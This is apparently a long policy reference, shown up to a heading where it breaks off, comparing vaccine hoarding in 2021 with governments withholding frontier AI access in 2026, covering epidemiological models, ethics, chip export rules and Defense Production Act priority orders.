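Northeastern University's *If rich countries monopolize COVID-19 vaccines* said that hoarding could cause twice as many deaths. The percentages imply about 1.7 times as many, since 67% of the deaths would still have happened with hoarding and 39% without it. The team warned against basing decisions on a single model, and its own model assumed that almost nobody was immune when the vaccine was introduced.

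In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to infections, deaths and vaccinations in 152 countries up to the end of 2021, then simulated distributing the same doses differently. In the model, if countries had shared the vaccine fully from the start, 1.3 million fewer people would have died, a fall of about 13%. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones, which would have had less vaccine when they lifted their restrictions.

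So hoarding did harm the world as a whole, but less than the earlier model suggested, and rich countries gained from it in the short run. If people in those countries had responded to having less vaccine by keeping restrictions for longer, worldwide deaths would have been 84 per 100,000 people instead of 133. Moore and colleagues call this response highly speculative, and few governments would have wanted to ask for it after a year of lockdowns.

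The timing of donations mattered. In Moore and colleagues' model, most of the benefit disappeared when countries vaccinated everyone over 40 before sharing, because the virus had already spread through much of the poorer world. Sharing once everyone over 65 had been offered a vaccine preserved far more of the benefit.

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries between October 2020 and October 2021. It estimates that vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths, including about 149,000 in Indonesia. Starting when the United States did, with no extra doses, would have prevented 6% to 50%. These figures measure what poorer countries lost by going without, but they don't show what sharing would have achieved, because Gozzi and colleagues added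 doses for these countries without taking them from anyone else.

### When giving vaccine away helps the giver

If hoarding vaccines lowers deaths at home, appeals to self-interest will not persuade governments to share them. In some modeled scenarios, hoarding does not lower deaths at home, mostly because a country that leaves others unvaccinated may later import a more dangerous variant.

In *To Give or Not To Give?*, Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch (2023) model a simple case with two regions of 100,000 people each. One region, the donor, controls 1,500 vaccine doses a day for 180 days. People move from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then recover or die. Vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus, pass it on or die of it. Once enough unvaccinated people in the other region have been infectious for long enough, a variant that spreads twice as fast appears there, and it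 reaches the donor 15 days later.

If the donor vaccinates its own people first, the variant appears after 42 days, and 468 people die in the donor region and 1,105 across both regions. If it gives the doses away first, the variant appears after 99 days, and deaths fall to 450 in the donor region and 808 across both. The donor can wait because its people cut their contacts when cases rise, which keeps the first wave moderate. Both regions finish vaccinating before the variant arrives.

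Without a variant, the donor does better to keep its doses, because 274 of its people die if it does and 440 if it gives them away. Keeping them is also better if the variant can arise at home as well as abroad. Holleran and colleagues then changed their assumptions in 19 ways, and keeping the doses was better for the donor in 12 of them. Donating helped the donor most when it had few infections at the start, when vaccination went quickly, when people reduced their contacts early and when the variant was much more contagious.

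*International Vaccine Allocation* (Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch, 2023) uses a more elaborate model, in which the donor is twice as large as each of two other regions. A computer searches for the schedule that minimises the donor's own deaths. In the baseline case, the donor does best by giving vaccine away for about five weeks and then vaccinating its own people. Compared with keeping the doses, this cuts its deaths from 415 to 402 and total deaths from 1,028 to 814. Giving everything away first cuts the total further, to 739, but raises the donor's deaths to 418. Here too, keeping the doses is best for the donor if variants can arise anywhere or if people do not reduce their contacts.

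That first condition is a weak point. The Alpha variant first appeared in England, although Delta arose in India when few people there had been vaccinated, and Omicron probably arose in southern Africa. A government deciding in December 2020 could not have known where the next variant would come from.

Bocconi University describes a different model, in which travellers carry the virus between countries. Suppose the United States has reached herd immunity, the point at which too few people can still catch the virus for it to spread, and a foreign country is close, with 45% of its people susceptible when herd immunity requires 35% or fewer. Using the remaining vaccine at home would cut American deaths by about two thirds, but donating it would stop the foreign outbreak that causes those deaths. If both countries are far from herd immunity, the United States protects its people better by using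 the vaccine at home. Early 2021, when vaccine was scarcest, looked more like the second case.

### Did national money speed things up?

Advance purchases helped make vaccines available sooner, as well as deciding who got them first. By October 2020 the American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had spent at least $12 billion on vaccine contracts. Moderna received about $2.5 billion of public money for development, trials and production. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken four years, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. Public money was not the only reason, since the research behind the vaccines was years old, but it let companies build capacity before they knew whether they would need it. Hafner and colleagues, who criticise vaccine nationalism, accept that the race between the United States, China and Russia could help produce a vaccine, though they worry about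 hasty approvals.

An international fund could have paid the same companies in advance, as Bollyky and Bown proposed. The argument for national money therefore depends on whether parliaments would have voted for as much, as quickly, without a promise that their own voters would benefit first. COVAX's slow fundraising suggests that they would not.

### How far a state may favour its own residents

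Few ethicists who wrote about COVID-19 vaccines thought that a government should treat its own residents exactly like everyone else. Ferguson and Caplan argue that members of a community have duties to each other, as parents have to their children. Leaders have also promised to protect their citizens. But all people deserve protection equally, so a government has two real duties that can conflict. Ferguson and Caplan think it is wrong to treat the duty to one's own citizens as mere selfishness. They accept a "good" vaccine nationalism that respects both duties and reject an "ugly" one that denies the equal worth of foreigners.

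Ferguson and Caplan (2021) do not say how many doses a good nationalist may keep. They deny that duties to citizens always outweigh duties to others, and in a reply to the philosopher Nicole Hassoun they complained that she had attributed that view to them.

*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) argues that a government may keep vaccine until deaths from the disease fall to the level of a bad influenza season, provided it also takes reasonable public health measures. After that, it must do its part to reduce deaths elsewhere. The paper uses influenza as the benchmark because societies already live with that risk without locking down. A government could not keep more on the grounds that it had developed the vaccine, raised taxes to pay for it, wanted to end every economic burden or had handled the epidemic badly.

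Their rule fits quite well with Moore and colleagues' findings that vaccinating older people first reduces deaths fastest and that sharing doses soon afterwards still saves many lives abroad. The rule would have forbidden vaccinating healthy young adults in rich countries while nurses in poor ones went without, as happened in 2021.

Fredette objects that the rule still has the wrong starting point. He takes the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond, and asks what the passer-by owes if he helped to put the child there. Fredette argues that rich countries have profited from colonialism, unfair trade and emissions that left poorer countries less healthy and less able to cope with a pandemic. The poorer countries might then deserve vaccine first. This depends on how much of a country's vulnerability in 2021 was caused by the conduct of others, which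 nobody has a good way to measure.

Even Gavi accepted some national priority, describing governments in *Equal, rapid access to COVID-19 vaccines won’t just save lives* as "duty-bound to prioritise their populations" and asking only that they also fund access for others. By then, about 35 wealthier countries had spent more than $10 billion to reserve over half of the projected supply.

### Why leaders kept the doses

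Domestic politics explains the hoarding at least as well as epidemiology does. Political scientists describe international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader must satisfy other governments and voters at home with the same decision. Voters notice at once when their own vaccinations are late, but they benefit from vaccinating people abroad only later, if at all, and politicians cannot show them the variants this prevented.

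In the United States, Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of November 2020. A senator proposed a law to give Americans first claim on any vaccine developed with federal money, and Trump signed an order that allowed sharing only after all Americans had access. In Israel, Benjamin Netanyahu, also facing an election, centred his campaign on rapid vaccination and paid Pfizer a high price for doses. In Britain, Boris Johnson needed a way out of an unpopular lockdown.

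Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, helped launch COVAX with a promise to take vaccines to every corner of the world. She then came under pressure from member states, six of which questioned Europe's readiness in a letter. The Trump administration had also been rumoured to be trying to buy exclusive access to a German company's vaccine. Von der Leyen was soon calling and texting the heads of drug companies to secure doses for the EU.

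Critics of COVAX argue that its founders should have expected this, because the programme worked only if powerful governments agreed to let some of their own citizens wait, and nothing obliged them to. These critics would have preferred to share the knowledge of how to make vaccines, so that factories in Africa, Asia and Latin America could supply their own regions without making people in rich countries wait longer. In October 2020, South Africa and India proposed suspending patent rules for this purpose. The WHO had set up a pool for sharing technology that May, but no major company had licensed a vaccine through it by the end of 2021.

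Voters would give up less if governments waived vaccine patents than if they shared doses, but drug companies would give up a great deal, and the governments that hoarded doses mostly sided with the companies. The United States began supporting a waiver in May 2021, but WTO members did not agree on one until June 2022, and it was much narrower. New factories would also have needed time and the companies' know-how, so they probably could not have relieved the shortage of early 2021.

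Researchers still disagree about how much harm hoarding did and whether rich countries could have gained by sharing, but they broadly agree that it was predictable. In 2020, Bollyky and Bown predicted it from the record of 2009 and the scramble for masks, and African leaders complained that COVAX did not oblige companies to fill their orders. Many heads of government appealed to the common interest, but this did not stop the hoarding. In late 2021, high-income countries were also taking most of the world's booster doses while most poorer countries were still far behind on first vaccinations.

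## What carries over from vaccines to AI

Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, so in early 2021 each dose that a country exported left one of its own residents waiting longer. Much of the politics of vaccine hoarding followed from that.

A developer can copy a model's weights to a data centre in Tokyo and still have them in Virginia, but a chip serving a customer in Tokyo can't serve one in Ohio at the same time. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) separates the cost of training, which a developer pays about once per generation of models, from the cost of inference (running the finished model), which it pays every time someone uses the model.

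Grogan also thinks the cost of inference is approaching zero, but that is true at best of older models. Leicht explains in *Cut Off* that better efficiency will make this year's best model cheap next year, but next year's best model will probably cost more to run than this year's. Leicht calls access to a frontier model "a zero-sum game" and contrasts it with office software, which Microsoft could supply to one more country at almost no cost. "Zero-sum" is too strong over several years, because developers can build more data centres, but it is about right for an emergency of a few weeks.

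Unlike vaccines or masks, compute also can't be stored, because unused chip time is lost. Cutting off foreign users therefore relieves a shortage only while domestic users have work for the chips.

### Shortage and danger as motives

Governments withhold goods because they are scarce or because they are dangerous, and scarcity explains almost all of vaccine policy in 2021. Italy stopped the shipment to Australia because doses were short, not because it feared misuse.

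Leicht lists several fears about AI. Criminals or hostile states might use a model for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, thieves might steal its weights from a badly guarded data centre abroad, and competitors might train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. He adds that an intelligence agency may have a less defensive motive, which is to exploit the software flaws a new model finds before anyone repairs them.

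In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, officials cited national security and a suspected way around a model's safeguards, not a lack of capacity.

Outsiders can check a claim of shortage against prices and waiting times, but they have much less evidence to check a government's claim that a model is dangerous. RUSI objects that the threshold in the June executive order on early government access is classified, so outsiders cannot see which models it covers or why.

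### A rule for withholding access

The rule below is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. It weighs what a government gains by cutting off one foreign customer against what it loses. The government withholds access when

*cL* + *qD* > *R* + *G* + *T*

- *c* is the compute that the customer uses, and *L* is what a unit of compute is worth at home during the crisis.
- *q* is the chance that the customer's access leads to serious misuse or a leak, and *D* is the damage that would follow.
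- *R* is the revenue from the customer, *G* is the goodwill of the customer's government, and *T* is the retaliation to expect from it.

In this example, a customer uses 10 units of compute and brings in revenue worth 15 and goodwill worth 5. Its government retaliates only in the last row of the table.

| Situation | *cL* | *qD* | Gain from withholding | Loss from withholding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
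| Normal times, *L* = 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | continues |
| Shortage, *L* = 2.5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 | stops |
| Danger, *L* = 1, *q* = 0.001, *D* = 20,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | stops |
| Same danger, *L* = 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20 | stops |
| Same danger, *L* = 1, *T* = 12 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 32 | continues |

In the shortage, access resumes once new data centres bring *L* down to 2. When the model is dangerous, new data centres do not restore access, because *qD* alone is 20 and any *L* above zero is then enough to keep the customer cut off. Retaliation worth 12 would keep the customer connected in either case.

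The decision about danger depends on *q*, which nobody can measure, whereas health ministers in 2021 could at least count doses. With *L* at 1, access stops once *q* passes 1 in 2,000. An official who puts the chance at 1 in 4,000 would let the customer keep access, while a colleague who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would not, and neither has the evidence to convince the other.

For vaccines *q* was zero, so a government only had to compare the value of doses at home with what it would lose by blocking exports. The EU stood to lose a great deal when it considered holding back vaccine from Britain, because Britain could have stopped sending lipids. India stood to lose almost nothing when it cut off countries that had nothing to withhold in return.

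The rule leaves out several things. *D* should include only the harm that a cut-off prevents, which is small if an attacker can do the same job with an open-weight model. The revenue goes to the developer, so a government that counts only its share in taxes will cut customers off sooner. Governments can also restrict access without ending it, by capping a customer's use, which lowers *c*, or by requiring identity checks, which lower *q*. Leicht expects something similar, with a new model going first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders and later to firms that pass a security check, while everyone else gets limited products such as a chatbot.

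### How scarce compute was in 2026

Developers spent much of 2026 rationing access. Leicht wrote in May that leading developers kept running short of compute and cutting back what they offered, and that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity even at its rival xAI. In October Anthropic was still struggling to get enough compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). When demand outruns its long-term contracts, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which costs more. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the investment boom for shortages of AI chips and of the memory chips used with them.

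Patience, who writes about business technology, reports a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude had their work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures probably overstate the physical shortage of chips because they include the limits on subscription plans, which a developer might keep even if it had chips to spare.

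A developer that can't serve everyone may still have a large reserve in the chips it uses for research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In an emergency, the government could tell the company to pause its research and use those chips for hospitals, and no foreign customer would lose access. But a pause would conflict with Washington's aim of keeping American developers ahead of China. Some of the chips might also serve users poorly, since Amazon, for one, has designed separate chips for training and inference. Still, vaccine makers had no comparable reserve in early 2021.

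By late November compute was becoming easier to get. SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. Brokers said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Supply should keep growing. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

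These signs are compatible with the complaints of Claude's users, because a company can be short of the newest chips and have no use for old ones. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had fallen about 9% since early November but were still 48% higher than in late August.

Chip rental prices in normal times are also a poor guide to a crisis. Masks were cheap in 2019, before the pandemic made them scarce. If an attack led thousands of hospitals and banks to turn to the same model in the same week, *L* would rise sharply even if chips had been cheap the month before.

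### First call for American buyers

American lawmakers have tried to pass a law based on the shortage motive, though for chips, not models. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, gave the reason in ARI's *Senate NDAA includes US first AI chip sales provision*: "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use".

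If chips are scarce, a chip sold to Germany leaves one fewer for American buyers, just as a chip sold to China does. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described an early version of the GAIN AI Act as putting Americans ahead of allies. But the version that the Senate passed in October 2025 covered only sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported it, said in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) that American customers should not have to wait behind China's technology companies. So under the bill, shortage was a reason to withhold chips only from countries that Washington already distrusted.

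The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, its AI adviser, urged senators to drop the measure and wanted American firms to sell more widely, especially to allies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* that the bill would cover even older chips. Nvidia also lobbied against it. By December the measure had lost support, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill.

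Its main idea returned within weeks in a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had normally refused licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. From 15 January 2026 it considered them case by case. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

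- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- it will not divert factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced kind for American users;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received.

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China at most 200,000. The regulation loosened an export control based on danger and added a test for shortages.

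Congress may soon put that test into statute. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports will not undermine American supply, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the act and other chip measures on 3 December 2026, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. His was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach it to this year's defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed that bill by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The immediate effect on supply would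 be small, since Nvidia had already stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

None of these measures gives American users priority over foreigners in access to a model. Leicht thinks this could come next, with American firms getting first access to the output of American models.

### Five differences from vaccines

The table compares the two cases on features that affect how readily a government would hoard.

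| Feature | Vaccines in 2021 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on hoarding of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of cut-off | Days or weeks | Hours | More likely |
| Substitutes | Other vaccines, also scarce | Open-weight models, some months behind | Less likely |
| Mutual dependence | Ingredients from other vaccine producers | Chips and chipmaking tools from a few allies | Less likely, but only towards those allies |
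| Holder's gain from sharing | Fewer variants, earlier recovery of trade | Revenue, influence, safer software | Less likely, except in a cyber conflict |
| Duration of the shortage | About a year | Can return with each new model | More likely |

Italy took six days to stop a single shipment of vaccine, whereas Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June order. Allies have no time to object to a cut-off that fast, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments abroad had no contractual remedy either. But the speed also removes one reason to act early. A government that expected a vaccine shortage had to block exports in advance because it couldn't get doses back once they had left the country. Washington can leave foreign customers connected until the day it wants the capacity.

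A customer with a fallback suffers less when its supply is cut off and has less reason to come back afterwards. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. An American government that cares about its influence abroad therefore has a reason to maintain foreign access to American models. That reason is weakest for cyber defence, where the best closed models have kept a clear lead over open-weight ones.

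Vaccine producers depended on each other for ingredients, and American AI developers similarly depend on foreign suppliers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the chips. These countries could withhold supplies if the United States withheld its models, but the effect would be slow. If the Netherlands held back a machine today, chip output would suffer months or years later, while a hospital that lost access to an AI model would be affected the same day. Washington has not acted as if it feared this kind of retaliation. The MATCH Act, another of the bills that Faisal describes, would restrict sales of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

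Most countries have no place in this supply chain. Leicht suggests that they make American companies somewhat dependent on them by offering cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If they lost access, they would cut off the energy. In the example above, this threat would have to be worth at least 10 to keep a customer connected to a dangerous model.

A producer state that shares a model earns money towards the next one and keeps customers away from its rivals. Sacks made a similar argument for chips, and in 2025 his side won. Sharing may also make the producer state safer, because defenders abroad repair flaws in software that its own citizens use. But an ally could turn a shared model against the country that supplied it, which was not possible with a vaccine, and an agency that hopes to exploit a flaw loses the chance when foreigners fix it. The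 case for sharing could therefore weaken quickly in a cyber conflict.

The vaccine shortage eased within about a year because factories caught up. Chip production is rising too, but each new model can set off new competition for the compute to run it. Governments may also restrict a model because it is dangerous. Withholding it prevents little once an open-weight model can do the same harm, but by then the developer may have a stronger model that raises the same concern. Restrictions on AI would therefore probably start faster than vaccine bans and return more often, and countries outside the chip supply chain would be the most exposed.

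### Nuclear materials and encryption

Some people would compare frontier AI to uranium or encryption instead of vaccines, and they have a good case. Governments control enriched uranium because it is dangerous, regardless of supply. The US government also cited danger when it cut foreigners off from a frontier model, whereas no government withheld vaccines because it feared them.

Nuclear history also shows how long such a restriction can last. In 1946 the US Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear weapons information, even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. A larger supply of uranium would not have persuaded the US to resume sharing, just as more compute does not restore access in the example above.

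The comparison with uranium fits large clusters of chips better than it fits AI models. Uranium is rare and hard to process, whereas *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* describes chips and machine-learning models as "absolutely everywhere" in its introduction to an interview with Lennart Heim, a researcher on the control of computing power. Heim thinks that limiting access to supercomputers may be the best way to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. A frontier model also has paying customers in almost every trade, so a government that withholds one gives up far more revenue and goodwill than it would by withholding uranium.

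The United States gave up most of its restrictions on encryption exports by 2000, when foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. That precedent is a good guide to what happens once a model's weights are public, but a poor one for a closed model, whose weights never reach the customer. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, which the seller of an encryption program could not do. Conditions on use can therefore lower *q*, so a government that fears a model has choices short of a ban.

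The pandemic is still the closest precedent for a time when everyone wants the same scarce capacity and leaders must explain to their own citizens why foreigners are getting some of it. Nuclear and encryption controls are better guides to how governments treat an AI model they fear, but neither involves a queue.

A large cyberattack would probably produce both motives at once, and officials might cite one while acting on the other. The details of a restriction can help distinguish them. For instance, a government worried only about capacity would have little reason to cut off people who use hardly any compute. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

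## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

A government that is short of something can make companies on its territory serve it first. In the United States, the main law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that steel mills and tank factories would fill military orders ahead of civilian ones. Foreign customers can lose most of their supply because of a priority order, even if the order doesn't mention them.

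### What the Act allows

Three parts of the Act, known as titles, are still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates Title I's powers of compulsion by how far they go. The priority power lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before any other. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. He can also make a company accept a contract it would rather turn down. The allocation power lets him decide who receives materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the power since. Before controlling how a material reaches civilian buyers, the president must find that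 it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the defence need would otherwise cause real hardship in the civilian market.

Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise them or promise to buy what they make. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion in a 2021 pandemic law.

Title VII lets the government collect information from companies. It also lets competitors make voluntary agreements to meet a defence need, with some protection from antitrust law. In an AI emergency, rival developers might use such an agreement to pool their computing capacity. The Act once let the president requisition property too, but that power expired decades ago.

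The Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to cover energy, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. An administration could therefore use a priority order to put an ally's hospitals ahead of American retailers.

### A rated order from issue to delivery

Most rated orders are routine purchases for the armed forces. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years, according to a government audit that the law firm Haynes Boone cites in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an order goes like this:

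1. An authorised agency marks its order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. There are two levels, DO and DX. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of everything else.
2. The supplier accepts or rejects the order, within 15 working days for DO and 10 for DX. In an emergency it may have only hours. If it refuses, it must give its reasons.
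3. The supplier rearranges its work, but only as far as it must to meet the delivery date. Customers with ordinary orders wait.
4. If the supplier needs parts or services to fill the order, it passes the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs.
5. The supplier delivers, or warns the agency at once if it will be late.

If a supplier can't fill an order by the required date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, but Rozenshtein points out that the Commerce Department can override both of these grounds. The supplier must give the government the same terms as it would for a comparable ordinary order, and may not charge more.

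Anyone who wilfully disobeys a rated order faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives have reason to fear prosecution, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Obeying is much safer because, according to Haynes Boone, a company is not liable to its other customers for damages if it delays their orders to fill a rated order.

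### Ventilators, masks and vaccines

In the pandemic, officials used all the Title I powers within a few weeks. On 27 March 2020 President Trump ordered his health department to make General Motors accept and prioritise a ventilator contract. GM was already preparing to build ventilators with a small manufacturer, Ventec. On 8 April it received a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 of them by the end of August, which it fulfilled. By then American hospitals needed far fewer than officials had feared, and the United States gave thousands of ventilators to other countries. The order took little from anyone abroad because it turned a car company into a new source of supply.

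On 2 April Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to obtain as many respirator masks as it needed from the manufacturer 3M, whose masks already had buyers. The company said that officials had also asked it to stop sending American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. It publicly objected that other countries would retaliate and that the United States would end up with fewer masks. Four days later the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and would keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. Retaliation was the main argument for 3M, which made masks in the United States and abroad, but Grassia and colleagues left it out of their simulation of export bans.

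FEMA then applied the allocation power directly to exports. From 7 April, customs officers held outgoing shipments of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves while FEMA decided whether to let them leave, buy them, or send them back to the domestic market. FEMA soon exempted most shipments to Canada and Mexico, but kept a version of the rule until mid-2021. It was openly using the Act to restrict exports, although Congress had written it to direct production.

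The effect was harder to see for vaccines. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2021 the Biden administration added ratings to help Pfizer get filling pumps and filtration equipment. Since a rating passes down the supply chain, a filter maker with orders from several countries had to fill the American programme's orders first. The ratings probably sped up American production, but it is hard to say by how much because the same companies were also receiving billions of dollars in advance purchases.

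### Did the ratings starve the Serum Institute?

The Serum Institute complained about American priority orders for filters, disposable bags and cell-culture materials. In April 2021 the institute's head, Adar Poonawalla, publicly asked President Biden to lift the "embargo" on raw materials. American officials replied that there was no embargo.

Both could be right. Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 filters a month and has rated orders for 900. With no export ban, it can export the other 100, but a customer in India who used to buy 300 will get 100 at most. The supplier may also hold some of those back in case another rated order arrives.

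Two later American decisions suggest that the ratings did hold supplies back. In late April the administration redirected its own order of AstraZeneca manufacturing supplies to India, which it said was enough for more than 20 million doses. The materials were therefore available, but the United States had reserved them for a vaccine its regulators had not authorised. In June it removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorised vaccine in the country, and let suppliers decide whose orders to fill first.

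The ratings can't explain most of what poorer countries lost, though. Poonawalla said the shortage mainly affected the Novavax vaccine, which his company was preparing to make, not the AstraZeneca vaccine it was already producing. Production of the AstraZeneca vaccine continued on a large scale, but India's export halt kept those doses from other countries. Vaccine makers everywhere also wanted the same bags and filters at once, so some orders would have been late even without the ratings.

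The ratings therefore seem to have acted as a partial export ban on vaccine inputs, which delayed a second Indian vaccine by an unknown amount. They were also easier to deny than a ban, because a priority rating is part of a private contract and the foreign customer is told only that its order is late. An export licence refusal, like Italy's in 2021, is a decision that the other country can contest.

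### The same order for an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer can handle 100 units of work at a time and uses 60 for customers at home and 40 for customers abroad. A cyberattack hits American hospitals, and a federal agency places a rated order for 30 units. That leaves 70 units for the developer's other customers, and the order doesn't specify which of them must get less.

| How the developer makes room | Government | Other customers at home | Customers abroad | Loss abroad |
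|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts all other customers equally | 30 | 42 | 28 | 30% |
| Protects customers at home | 30 | 60 | 10 | 75% |
| Rents 15 more units, then cuts equally | 30 | 51 | 34 | 15% |
| Takes 30 units from its own research | 30 | 60 | 40 | none |

The developer might well protect its domestic customers, because some would be hospitals and power companies with their own claim to priority and the rest would complain to members of Congress. If the government's order rose to 40 units, protecting domestic customers would leave foreign customers with nothing, even though no official had issued an export rule. The developer would also have a defence in American courts if foreign customers sued it over the delay.

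Renting more capacity would shift the loss to other customers. The developer could pass its priority rating on to a cloud company, which would then have to delay 15 units of another customer's work, perhaps that of a Frankfurt bank that has no dealings with the developer.

The developer could take chips from research, which would spare its customers but delay its next model. Vaccine makers had no such reserve in 2021. Under the priority power, the developer largely chooses among these options. Under the allocation power, the president could try to make the choice himself, for instance by ordering the developer to serve American users first or stop research.

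With 130 units of capacity, the developer could fill the government's order and serve everyone else as before. The order would do little for an official who feared the model, because it gives the government priority but does not stop the developer from serving others.

### The 2023 reporting rule

The federal government first used the Act on AI developers to get information. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI invoked Title VII to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

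The rule did not require any company to serve anyone. But Rozenshtein thinks the rule makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, even though it does little to settle whether any particular demand under Title I would be lawful.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

The first threat to use Title I against a frontier developer came in a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

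That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

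These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the armed forces to use and the other that they needed it. Neither was a response to a shortage. The Pentagon wasn't waiting behind other customers, and Hegseth told Anthropic in the same meeting that he had many other vendors.

### Old product or new product?

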